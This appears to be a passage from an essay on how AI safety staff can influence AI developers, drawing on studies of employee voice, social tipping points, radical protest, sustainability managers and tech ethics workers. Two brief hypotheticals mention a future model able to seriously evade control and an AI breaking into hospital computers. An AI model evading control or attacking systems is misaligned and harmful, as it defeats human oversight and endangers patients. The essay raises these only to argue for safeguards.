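By Burris's definitions, however, a safety objection can be supportive. An evaluator who resists a plan to drop an existing test is defending an accepted practice. Demanding that Anthropic pause if its protections fell short was supportive while the company was committed to doing so, and has been challenging since it dropped that commitment. Written commitments may therefore help insiders even when nobody can enforce them, because whoever wants to depart from them has to make the case. Burris did not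 test what happens when an employee defends a policy that her manager wants to abandon, and the manager may not see that as support.

*A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) also found that employees who gave more warnings tended to have worse job performance, while those who made more suggestions tended to have better performance. When studies did not separate the two, speaking up had a moderate association with performance, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people did their core tasks and how much they helped out generally. Combining suggestions and warnings in one measure can therefore hide their opposite associations with performance.

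It is unclear whether warnings cause the lower performance. Managers may mark people down for giving them, but a badly run team could also produce both more warnings and worse work. Giving warnings does seem to feel worse than making suggestions. *The Social Aftershocks of Voice*, which combines experiments with a daily study of pairs of co-workers, found that people felt proud after making suggestions, but after giving warnings they felt anxious about how others had taken them. For this reason alone, a researcher could gradually shift from warnings to suggestions without deciding to.

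For a safety researcher, a manager's rating matters mainly because it affects her later influence. A company could rate her as difficult and still fix the flaw she found, or praise her openness and release the model unchanged. Burris's measure of whether managers endorsed an idea is closer to measuring a decision, but endorsing an idea in an experiment has no consequences for the manager. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) looked instead at the performance of whole units, and found that the usefulness of speaking up depended on whether employees spoke to peers or superiors, and inside or outside their own unit. That fits Kellogg's findings in the hospitals she studied, where complaining at lunch was not enough.

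None of these studies observed executives deciding whether to delay a product worth billions because of a small chance of disaster. Restaurant managers deal with staff rotas and slow kitchens, and they soon find out whether a suggestion worked. Executives under heavy commercial pressure are unlikely to welcome warnings more than restaurant managers do, so the direction of the results probably carries over to AI developers, though the size of the effects may not. Because safety staff are paid to give warnings, their managers could be less offended by them, but also quicker to dismiss them as what safety staff always say.

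### Tipping a group's convention

If one objector suffers for speaking, several might do better together. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority must be before everyone else gives way. They put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed both partners a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. The partners earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not, and they could see only their own and each other's choices. Every group soon settled on one name.

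The researchers then added confederates who always used a new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the players, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with a larger minority, most of the ordinary players switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

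A small model shows why there is a threshold. Suppose that each player remembers her last 12 partners, copies the name that most of them used, and tosses a coin if it is a tie. Let *p* be the share of people now using the new name, and let *f(p)* be the chance that a player's memory leads her to choose it. If a share *C* of the group are confederates, the share using the new name in the next step is:

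C + (1 − C) × f(p)

When only the confederates use the new name, a player rarely meets enough of them in a row to switch. But each player who does switch makes it a little more likely that others will. With *C* at 20%, this process stalls when about 21% of the group are using the new name, but with *C* at 25%, it continues until the new name takes over. The threshold in this simplified version is about 24%, close to the 24.3% that the researchers' own simulations approach in large groups. The threshold depends on the assumptions, and would be lower if players had shorter memories. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not universal. Earlier theories and observations had suggested anything from 10% to 40%.

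The game differs from a release decision in important ways. The players did not care which name won and earned money only by matching, whereas executives have strong reasons to prefer releasing a model to holding it back. The players also had equal power. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide how to proceed, and if a quarter of the staff disagree, the rest are under no pressure to match them. The players tried again every round, but executives may make a particular release decision only once. And the confederates risked nothing by being stubborn for the whole game, while an employee who insisted on her own name for everything would soon lose her colleagues' goodwill.

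The result may apply better to habits that colleagues share because matching each other is convenient. Suppose a team of 24 evaluators usually writes that a model "is safe", and six of them start writing only which tests it passed. Colleagues who edit joint reports with them might find it easier to adopt the new wording than to keep changing it back. That convenience would not help six evaluators who wanted to postpone the launch. The researchers' simulations suggest that a mild preference for the old habit would raise the threshold only slightly, though they did not test this on people.

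### Radical flanks

Like safety staff, some protesters outside AI companies press developers to be careful. Their effect on support for the movement's moderates, called the radical flank effect, could be positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative if people blame the whole movement for what the radicals do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments, one with 1,116 people reading about animal rights groups and one with 1,656 reading about climate groups. Each participant first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately, then about a moderate group described the same way to everyone.

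In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics were blocking traffic and office entrances, throwing blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocating violence. The climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The moderate alternatives were peaceful demonstrations and teach-ins. The researchers presented each set of radical tactics together, so the results cannot show whether blocking traffic alone would have had any effect.

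Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group slightly, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the second. Support for the moderates was no higher among people who read about a group with a radical aim, ending all fossil fuel use within a year, than among people who read about a group with a 15-year plan. These experiments give little support to the common claim that extreme demands help moderates by widening the range of acceptable opinion, at least when the demands come from peaceful groups.

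Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them. In the first experiment, that support was 2.99, compared with 3.94 when the group protested peacefully, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which the researchers acknowledge probably made the contrast stronger than it would be in everyday life.

Tests of the effect elsewhere have had mixed results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment on 8,001 French citizens, who read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate group. They reduced support for the activists and for climate policies, and made people less willing to join the movement. These losses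 were larger for more extreme actions. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two smaller experiments, with 485 and 455 participants. In the first, a radical flank raised support for the moderates, but in the second it only lowered support for the radicals.

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protest damaged the activists' image but not support for the wider movement. In the much larger French experiment, the damage did extend to the wider movement, so it would be unwise to assume that only the radicals will be harmed.

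The effects of real protests seem weak and temporary. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, found an increase, but Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, describe the support from surveys around real events as very small. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, examined 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. When coverage of Last Generation, a group that blocks roads, increased, articles over the next month were more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future. Comments also became more favourable on left-leaning news sites, but less favourable on right-leaning ones. The gains did not last.

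Protesters may help moderates more by drawing attention to a particular question. Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil, a British group known for disrupting traffic and sporting events, did little to raise awareness of climate change, which was already high, but pushed politicians to publicly address new oil and gas licences. If protesters did the same for a specific AI practice, such as using untested models inside a company, a safety researcher with a proposal ready would have a better chance of getting executives to read it.

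All of these studies measured what the public thinks or what newspapers and their readers write. An executive deciding on a launch date, however, knows the researcher personally and may wonder whether she helped the protesters or gave them information. Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates might benefit more if they distanced themselves from radicals. For a safety researcher, that could mean criticising the people outside the company she relies on to tell her when she has drifted.

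## Long case studies: corporate sustainability managers

The position of corporate sustainability managers is probably the closest long-running parallel to that of AI safety staff. Their job is to reduce the damage that their company's main business causes. Companies facing protesters can offer some of them jobs, and hiring sustainability managers absorbed part of the environmental movement. The sociologist Philip Selznick had earlier studied this kind of absorption, called co-optation, at the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government agency. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he found that co-optation changed the agency as well as the outsiders.

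### What co-optation did to the TVA

Congress created the TVA in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the South. The agency had powerful enemies, including private electricity companies, so its leaders looked for local support. They promised to work through the valley's existing institutions. In farming, these were mainly the state agricultural colleges and their networks of advisers, who distributed the TVA's fertiliser and ran its demonstration farms.

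*Philip Selznick* (Betz, 1964), a thesis on Selznick's theory, quotes his definition of co-optation as an organisation absorbing new people into its leadership or policy-making as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence". On this definition, either side may end up changing the other. The colleges were close to the richer farmers and their lobby, and the TVA's own agricultural staff came to share their views. The staff sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers, and pushed the TVA to abandon its policy of keeping a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs. The TVA protected its electricity programme but gave up much of what reformers had hoped it would do for farming.

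Selznick distinguished two kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives people a public role and a share of the responsibility, but little power. In informal co-optation, it gives real influence to groups strong enough to threaten it, usually without admitting it. The TVA did both. Local associations took part in its programmes, but families living on the planned site of the Norris Dam still had to move because the agency could take their land.

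Some safety arrangements at AI developers could be formal co-optation. Letting 200 employees read Anthropic's unredacted Risk Report gives staff a chance to correct the public version, but it also spreads responsibility. If nobody objects, executives can later point out that 200 people read it. To judge whether staff have real influence, we would need to know whether their objections have changed any reports and whether executives have ever changed a decision because they needed the staff's support.

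According to Betz, Selznick thought that leaders need consent to run an organisation, and that people never behave purely as its tools but bring their own interests and loyalties to work. A company that hires a hundred people who fear a catastrophe will therefore get some of their fear along with their skills. But the same reasoning applies to everyone else whose support the company needs. The groups that changed the TVA were those with the power to hurt it, which did not include tenant farmers. Investors and large customers can probably hurt an AI developer more than its safety team can, so informal co-optation may move the company further from the team's views.

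*Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis of the TVA, emphasises conflict more, identifying New Deal disputes, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination" as critical events in the agency's early development. If that is right, an insider should worry more about who wins her company's fights over control than about whom it consults. Selznick's account is also based on one agency, so it shows that co-optation can change the organisation doing the absorbing, but not how often.

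### Conviction and the business case

Wright, Nyberg and Grant (2012), in *Hippies on the Third Floor*, studied absorption from the point of view of the people absorbed. They interviewed 36 sustainability managers and consultants in large Australian corporations across various industries. The interviews covered their careers, daily work and attitudes to the environment and climate change.

The researchers found that the managers moved between three identities. As a "green change agent", a manager tried to win colleagues over to environmental improvements. As a "rational manager", she presented the same improvements as sensible business, with figures for costs and risks. As a "committed activist", she expressed stronger convictions about the climate and was more willing to criticise business. The identity she adopted depended partly on whether she was talking to executives, colleagues or people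 outside work.

They also told stories about their careers that made these identities fit together. Wright and colleagues sorted the stories into five types: achievement, transformation, epiphany, sacrifice and adversity. Someone whose project has failed can describe the failure as one more obstacle in a long struggle, which may help her carry on. It may also stop her from noticing that she is making no progress, since more failures would fit the story equally well.

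Arguing from the business case let the managers act on their convictions without asking the company to share them. But the business case also determines which proposals succeed. Suppose a manager has ten proposals. Four save money and would each cut emissions by 1,000 tonnes, while the other six cost money and would each cut them by 5,000 tonnes. If executives approve only the proposals that save money, she wins 40% of her proposals and could reasonably feel that her career is going well, but the company makes only 12% of the possible cuts.

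The 36 interviews are good evidence of how sustainability specialists explain their work to themselves and to a sympathetic researcher, but they can't show whether the companies' emissions fell. People who had left the field in frustration might have told less coherent stories.

### Ten years at five companies

Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg then examined what happened to the companies' commitments. *An Inconvenient Truth* (2017) covers five large corporations operating in Australia between 2005 and 2015: a bank, an insurer, a manufacturer, a media company and an energy company. All had publicly presented themselves as leaders on climate change, but in each case the ambitious early promises gave way to ordinary business concerns. Wright and Nyberg divide this process into three stages, which they call framing, localising and normalising.

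In the framing stage, executives described climate change as a business matter. They talked about innovation, leadership and opportunities that would benefit both the company and the environment, and avoided mentioning sacrifice or regulation. This was easy for the insurer because storms, floods and bushfires lead to claims, so its executives could treat climate change as another risk to understand and manage.

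General statements like these invited criticism. Environmentalists suspected the companies were only improving their image, while some managers and investors thought the companies were going too far. In the localising stage, the companies responded with specific projects. They saved energy, sold "green" products, encouraged employees to change their habits and argued publicly for action on climate change. They also measured the results in terms other managers would respect, such as money saved, products sold and employee satisfaction. At the insurer, climate change became a routine part of assessing and pricing risk.

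These projects drew more criticism, especially from people who thought the work distracted the company from making money. In the normalising stage, executives scaled the projects back or merged them into broader programmes for "sustainability" or "resilience". New chief executives at some companies wanted to go back to basics. A senior manager in insurance said the climate work had been nice to have in good times, but the company had to return to its core business in hard times.

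Wright and Nyberg conclude that criticism drove the process, because it kept exposing the conflict between what the climate required and what the business wanted. Each compromise lasted until somebody showed that it satisfied neither. A safety researcher who shows that her company's tests fall short of its published framework may get better tests, but the company could instead weaken the framework to match the tests. She may still be right to speak, since otherwise outsiders would go on trusting a promise that the company isn't keeping. She would do well to have allies ready to defend the framework before she points out the gap.

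Wright and Nyberg chose companies that were already prominent on climate change, so five declines out of five are weaker evidence than they look that such commitments cannot last. A company at its most enthusiastic has more room to lose enthusiasm than to gain it. If a leading company had only a 20% chance of still being a leader ten years later, simply because companies' priorities change, the chance that all five would have slipped would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

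National politics also changed. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, after which companies saved less money by cutting emissions. Some of the retreat might not have happened if the law had stayed in place. The study is better evidence of how commitments weaken than of how often they weaken.

### Optimists and sleepwalkers

More recent interviews suggest that people can see this weakness and remain enthusiastic. Salmenniemi (2025), in *Work in sustainability crisis*, analysed 20 interviews at seven Finnish companies in energy, construction, mobility and services. The interviewees included sustainability managers, human resources staff and people from business units. All seven companies belonged to the Climate Leadership Coalition, a business network whose members must have ambitious climate strategies and targets.

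Salmenniemi identified four ways in which the professionals talked about sustainability at work, three of them optimistic. In "trailblazing", adopting sustainable practices early gives a company an advantage over its competitors. In "experimentation", sustainability leads to creativity and efficiency, and in "passion", it gives people a sense of purpose. Salmenniemi calls the outlook behind all three the "ecological spirit of capitalism", which lets professionals believe that they can serve both the environment and the company's profits.

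The fourth way of talking, "sleepwalking", challenges that belief. It describes companies as considering sustainability only when forced to, and implies that the necessary changes go further than companies or societies seem ready to accept. The Australian companies' normalising stage might look much like this to someone working there.

One of the sustainability managers told the researchers that "being among the first ones creates a positive buzz". An AI developer can similarly argue that it has to be at the front of the industry to show others how to build safely. The argument is riskier for AI. A construction company usually does no harm by hurrying to sell the first low-carbon building material, but a developer that hurries to train a more capable model, even to study its dangers, also brings those dangers closer and may lead its rivals to hurry too.

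Salmenniemi also describes an older classification of environmental jobs. People in "light green" jobs react to problems superficially, those in "mid green" jobs make existing industries more efficient, and those in "dark green" jobs reject an economy based on growth. By analogy, most safety work at AI developers is probably mid green. Safety staff make each model less dangerous while the company builds the next one. A dark green safety researcher would ask whether the company should build the next model, and few companies would pay someone mainly to do that.

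Earlier studies Salmenniemi reviews were fairly pessimistic. They found that market reasoning easily constrains the people who are supposed to change it, and that businesses seldom change much even when sustainability becomes an explicit goal. Twenty interviews at companies that had joined a climate network can't show how common optimism or sleepwalking is elsewhere, or whether the optimists achieve more.

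### What companies have actually cut

In the late 1990s John Browne, the chief executive of the oil company BP, set a target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions from its own operations. Victor and House (2006), in *BP's Emissions Trading System*, reported that BP cut these emissions by more than 10% between 1998 and 2001. They interviewed managers and traders to find out how.

BP gave its business units emissions permits that they could trade with one another, though no money changed hands. The resulting cuts were real, but Victor and House concluded that the scheme worked mainly by making managers aware of ways to cut emissions that also saved money. Managers let the internal market operate until it cost more than the company would tolerate.

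The target also left out emissions from customers burning the oil and gas that BP sold, which are far greater than the emissions from extracting and refining it. In February 2025 BP announced it would cut its planned annual spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion and spend more on oil and gas. An equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety team that greatly improved security in the company's own offices but had no say over what the company released.

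Microsoft's sustainability staff won an internal carbon fee. Since 2012 the company has charged its own divisions for their carbon emissions and spent the money on energy efficiency, renewable energy and similar projects. The budget therefore grows with emissions, and staff don't have to argue for all of it again each year. Safety staff could ask for a similar charge on computing power, so that a larger training run would automatically bring more money for testing.

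But a company's emissions may rise even when its sustainability budget is growing. Microsoft's *2024 Environmental Sustainability Report* shows that the company's total emissions rose by 29% between 2020 and 2023. Emissions from its own operations and electricity fell by about 6%, but indirect emissions, mostly from suppliers, rose by 31%, largely because it was building data centres. The total might have risen further without the sustainability staff, but the report's figures don't show by how much.

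Safety teams can have the same problem. Suppose a new filter stops 90% of the harmful requests that used to succeed, but use of the model grows 14-fold, about as much as Anthropic's revenue grew over twelve months. If harmful requests grow at the same rate, the number that succeed will be 0.1 × 14, or 1.4 times what it was before, so misuse will rise by 40% despite the team's excellent work.

### What the two jobs have in common

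Sustainability managers and safety staff are both specialists in companies that other people run. A sustainability manager at an energy company can estimate what a new gas plant will emit, but she doesn't decide whether to build it. Having a specialist team also makes it easier for everyone else to assume somebody is dealing with the problem. At an AI developer, an engineer who notices odd behaviour in a model may assume the safety team already knows about it.

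Both also depend on a business case, which weakens as the possible harm grows, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose a release has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion and wipe out the developer, which is worth $1.5 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion for the world but only $1.5 billion for the shareholders. A delay that cost the company $5 billion would be well worth it for the world but not for the shareholders. Safety staff who rely on the business case will find it easier to get money to prevent embarrassing failures than to prevent the worst ones.

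Companies use both kinds of work in their publicity. A reputation for responsibility helps attract customers, recruits and sympathetic legislators, and can do so even if executives regularly overrule the specialists who earned it. This gives the specialists some power, because their public criticism would embarrass the company. But they may also be helping the company grow faster than their work can make it safer. As Buchter found among French activists, insiders can use a public promise to expose an employer that hasn't kept it, but only if someone can check whether the employer has done what it promised.

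The insurer's retreat suggests that commitments are really tested when business is bad. Leading AI developers have been growing very fast, so their recent safety spending is weak evidence of what they would spend after a fall in their share price or the loss of a large customer to a rival. A safety team could judge how secure it is by asking which parts of its budget a law or contract requires, because executives can cut the rest within weeks.

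### Skills and bargaining power

An insurer can dismiss its climate specialists and sell the same policies the next day, but an AI developer needs some of its safety staff to keep its product useful. The methods that make a model follow its instructions also make it more useful, and customers would notice if those methods failed. Alignment researchers and safeguards engineers therefore have more influence than most sustainability managers.

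The advantage is smaller for people whose findings mainly cause delay. If the evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities all resigned, the model would still work, and the company would need to replace them only if regulators, customers or its own leaders insisted on the tests. A researcher whose work is indispensable has a problem that the insurer's climate specialists did not have. The better she does her job, the easier it becomes to sell a more capable model. Technical skill therefore makes safety staff harder to ignore mainly on questions where the company already wants their help.

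Safety researchers can also find other jobs more easily than many sustainability managers can. Rival developers want people who understand advanced models, so a researcher's threat to leave is credible, and Hirschman thought such threats would make managers listen. The threat is strongest when several people who are hard to replace make it together. But shares that are still rising in value make leaving expensive. If a researcher moves to a rival, her old employer loses her skills, but the industry as a whole continues at the same speed. On balance, safety staff have enough bargaining power to get more from one company than the sustainability studies suggest, though perhaps not more from the industry.

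### Executives who share the fear

Sustainability managers often had to persuade executives that there was a serious problem, whereas the people running AI developers have warned of catastrophe themselves. Research on the energy industry suggests that executives' agreement that a problem is serious may achieve surprisingly little.

Allen, Marshall and Easterby-Smith, in *Living with contradictions*, studied senior managers at energy and power companies in northern Europe. They began with 13 telephone interviews in late 2009. None of the managers was formally responsible for sustainability, but all expressed concern about it. David, a group managing director, said that "we're not moving quickly enough" and mentioned his grandchildren. Duncan, a global managing director, worried that companies were missing their environmental targets and that industry was "still very much financially motivated".

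Both men were senior figures in the industry they criticised, yet like most of the others they seemed relatively untroubled. Allen and colleagues expected that the managers might struggle to reconcile their beliefs with their actions, as the Australian sustainability specialists had, but most did not try to. The researchers identified nine ways the managers distanced themselves and their companies from the problem, often by attributing it to other people. David, for instance, was frustrated by the lack of support for companies that could supply the answers.

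A chief executive who fears advanced AI can do the same by saying that his rivals would build it anyway. He may be right, as David may have been right that his industry lacked support. An insider can learn more by asking what he has done about the obstacle than by asking how worried he is. If he cannot slow down because of his rivals, he should want a law that slows everyone down, and the insider can check whether the company's lobbyists are asking for one.

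One of the energy managers reacted differently. This manager came to care whether their work was consistent with their beliefs, and the resulting discomfort led them to change course. The researchers suggest that conversations such as interviews can provoke this kind of reflection. A safety researcher who knows an executive well might therefore get further by asking him privately how he reconciles his fears with the schedule than by explaining the danger again. However, one manager is very little evidence for this, and most of the others remained comfortable despite having much the same chance to reflect.

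The comparison may be unfair to AI executives. The energy managers worked in an established industry, and nobody had hired them to make it sustainable, whereas some founders of AI companies started them because they were worried about the technology. Allen and colleagues describe another study of two British entrepreneurs who founded businesses mainly for environmental and social reasons. They cared about appearing consistent, but still felt "anxiety and discomfort" in trying to be both good for the environment and good at business. Founders like these are probably easier for an insider to persuade than David or Duncan because they want their actions to match their stated purpose, though they still need money to keep the company going.

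Safety staff whose colleagues share their fear therefore don't have to prove that the danger is worth discussing. The shared fear helps them much less when the company has to decide whether to accept a loss. It can also hide how little they have won, since everyone in a meeting may agree with a researcher without the launch date changing.

### How the harm arrives and who can measure it

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so even temporary cuts in emissions are worth making. If a company emits a million tonnes less each year for seven years and then returns to its old level, it has still kept seven million tonnes out of the atmosphere. BP's change of strategy in 2025 did not undo the cuts it had made in 2001.

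A safeguard against a sudden AI disaster may have no such lasting benefit. If a developer monitors its models carefully for seven years, then dismantles the monitoring a few months before it trains the first model that could seriously evade control, most of the protection is gone when it is needed. Only what the staff published or taught to others remains. The decline that Wright and Nyberg described would therefore be more dangerous at an AI developer than at an insurer if the worst harm is sudden and still some years away. If the harm comes soon, while the company is still enthusiastic about safety, the safeguards might be in place in time.

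Sudden harm gives insiders one advantage because it can be hard for their company to blame on others. No single storm is the fault of one energy company, and the people harmed by the company's emissions may live on another continent or not yet be born. But if an AI model breaks into a hospital's computers, its developer can be identified, and the developer's executives may have to answer for the break-in the same week. That gives them a selfish reason to prevent such incidents. The reason is much weaker for a catastrophe so large that nobody would be left to hold them responsible, or for one so unlikely in any given year that an executive can expect to retire first.

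Emissions are also easier to measure than AI risk. Companies disagree about which emissions to count, especially those of suppliers and customers, but they can express the result in tonnes. Anyone could read in Microsoft's report that its emissions had risen by 29% while the company was promising to cut them. No comparable unit exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe. A developer can report that it ran twice as many tests as last year, but this could mean that it was more careful, that its models had become more dangerous, or both.

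This makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a safety programme is turning into business as usual, and harder for insiders to prove it. But the Australian programmes declined despite being measured, and the measurement may have contributed. Once managers had justified climate projects by the money they saved, a new chief executive naturally judged them by the same standard. A safety team that reports only how many customers its filters have reassured could end up in the same position. The team would be safer if it agreed with executives in advance which results would delay a release, such as a model carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack without help, and recorded who agreed. A later executive could still abandon the agreement, but staff could show exactly what had changed.

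## Interviews: ethics and responsible-AI staff at technology companies

In interviews with researchers in the late 2010s and early 2020s, few ethics staff at technology companies described any formal agreement about what would delay a release. They looked for problems such as racial bias and invasions of privacy in software their employers planned to sell. These harms are far from the catastrophes that some AI safety staff fear, but technology companies resemble AI developers more than insurers or oil companies do.

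Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, called these staff "ethics owners", because companies call the person responsible for getting a project done its owner. The researchers interviewed 17 people, mostly team leaders with technical backgrounds, at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and also did fieldwork in the industry. They found that ethics owners criticised the industry while working within three of its beliefs: that technology can solve social problems, that the most talented people should solve them, and that the market rewards the best solutions.

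Ethics owners therefore tended to propose things engineers already liked, such as checklists and software that tests for bias. These were easy to adopt, but a team that had completed a checklist could feel it had finished with ethics. The third belief also limited what ethics owners could ask for. An executive said a company following rules that "kind of don't even exist" would be at a disadvantage, which is also the usual argument against an AI developer pausing alone.

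### Responsibility without authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and conferences. The ethics workers said their colleagues were mostly agreeable. But product managers controlled the time and money. Morgan, a former ethics worker, said sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch.

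Siva, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He thought ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Ali and colleagues call the ethics workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to persuade people they could not give orders to. The workers looked for allies, found out whose opinion counted on each team, and limited how often they asked for things. "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much," said Ayesha, a PhD student who had worked at several companies. They also put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on the others, so the teams that most needed a review may have been the least likely to get a thorough one.

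In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations for their paper *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven were volunteering time outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. The researchers compare them to Meyerson's tempered radicals. They excluded people who only did research, so their findings are a better guide to evaluators and safeguards staff than to many alignment researchers.

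An employee with responsibility but no authority may be blamed for something she could not have prevented. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious fault around the time of a launch, and would then have had to become a whistleblower with no protection. Ali and colleagues describe this as the individualisation of risk, in which each employee has to decide whether to endanger her own career because the company has no reliable process for stopping a harmful product. Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds faced the most pressure, and Ayesha said they were also the most invested in the work.

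At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto AI systems without being overruled. This would give ethics staff the authority they lacked. But veto holders have a reason to use the power rarely if the chief executive can replace them. Evaluators at Anthropic have a clearer mandate than Rakova's volunteers did, and the company has to publish a risk report, but the evaluators still depend on persuading the two people who decide.

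### One launch from start to finish

Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed complained that product teams consulted them too late. An invented product shows how this can happen.

A company plans to spend 26 weeks building and launching a tool that ranks job applicants. Executives choose the launch date with investors in mind, and the product manager divides up the time and money. Nobody invites the ethics reviewer to the first meetings, where she might have asked whether the company should use AI for this at all. In week 4 the team collects old hiring records, and in week 12 it starts training a model on them.

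The reviewer first sees the trained model in week 22. A week later she finds that it marks down older applicants, because past recruiters did. Correcting the records would take six weeks and retraining the model another two, so the launch would be five weeks late. If she had seen the records in week 4, the team could have corrected them before training began, without delaying the launch.

The team agrees that the reviewer has found a real problem. Sam, who used to work at a large technology company, said that nobody there had been antagonistic, but "there was more just this pressure to get this thing out". The product manager offers to add a warning, which the team can do in three weeks, and promises to correct the records for the next version. The reviewer could appeal to a vice-president, but he would have to answer for a missed date to prevent a harm that might never become public, and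 the tool launches on time.

A few months later, the engineers who understood the records have moved to other projects, and nobody has corrected the records. If a journalist then exposes the bias, the company may quickly fund the correction. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said disastrous media coverage was one of the most common reasons their organisations acted. Some raised this risk before any coverage appeared, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

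Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought that early reviews would remove most of the tension, and he wondered why teams came so late. One possible reason is that a late reviewer can ask only for changes that fit before the launch, so a product manager who wants to avoid extra work does better to wait.

Some evaluation at an AI developer has to happen late, because evaluators can't measure what a finished model can do before it exists. But they can test partly trained versions, and before anyone announces a release date, they can ask executives to set aside time for fixing problems. Asking for five weeks at that stage is much easier than asking for a five-week delay at the end.

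### Measures of success and reorganisations

Rakova and colleagues found that responsible-AI staff often had to describe their work using product teams' metrics, such as clicks, new users and the share of customers who leave, even when these did not fit. James, a PhD student, interned at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged. His team had to prove that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down to reduce harm. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

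Suppose slowing the platform costs $3 million a year and prevents a scandal that would cost $100 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year. The change prevents an average loss of $5 million a year, so it is worth making on financial grounds alone. But in 19 years out of 20 there would have been no scandal anyway, and the company's figures would show only the $3 million cost.

Others advised Dave early on to get the chief executive to make ethics one of the company's main targets, which he thought would have changed everything. The target might also have been a poor one. When ethics workers recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they needed, and often there was no agreed answer. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none.

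*Whose Safety?* (2026) compared 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 with 4,226 papers on AI ethics, and found that 93.8% of the safety papers and 68.5% of the ethics papers relied on automated measurements. A safety evaluator can therefore usually give a product manager a score, but the score may apply only to the test. Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on systems already in use, and about 1% studied people.

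Frequent reorganisations were another obstacle. James had three bosses in three months, and could not find out enough about earlier teams' work to avoid repeating it. Reorganisations do the most damage to staff who rely on persuasion, because a new manager still has to follow the company's written rules but has no reason yet to trust their judgement.

Some reorganisations could lead to earlier reviews. Microsoft defended breaking up a central ethics team by saying its members had moved into product teams, according to *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024). A reviewer inside a product team can see the data in week 4, but she may also report to the manager whose launch she would need to delay.

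### What engineers did about their concerns

Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21 of them for *It's about power* (2023). They let participants define "ethical concern" for themselves, then sorted the concerns by how much of the employer's business they called into question.

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
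| A bug | An error affecting the safety of construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | An app that tracked employees' locations, often on their own phones | The manager shared the concern but said that limiting the tracking was too much work |
| A whole product | Telecoms software that an engineer suspected was helping government surveillance | He did as little work as possible and found another job |
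| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought there was no point in raising it |

Widder and colleagues conclude that the larger concerns were harder to resolve. By the same logic, a safety researcher who reports a gap in a filter would probably get a better response than one who says the company should not train its next model. If the first researcher judges her influence by how many of her reports lead to a fix, she may overestimate her influence over whether the company trains that model.

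Engineers sometimes got their way by giving a reason other than their ethical concern. One worried that software for identifying faces would be used for surveillance. He persuaded his managers to work instead on checking whether two pictures showed the same person, partly by pointing out that the company lacked the staff for identification, which was harder. That argument would have stopped working once the company hired more people.

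Threatening to leave also worked occasionally. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not do it. Management then reconsidered the update. Another engineer heard that a client had cancelled a project after he resigned. But someone who turned down a contract on ethical grounds later thought he should have accepted it and done a bad job, because the company hired someone else.

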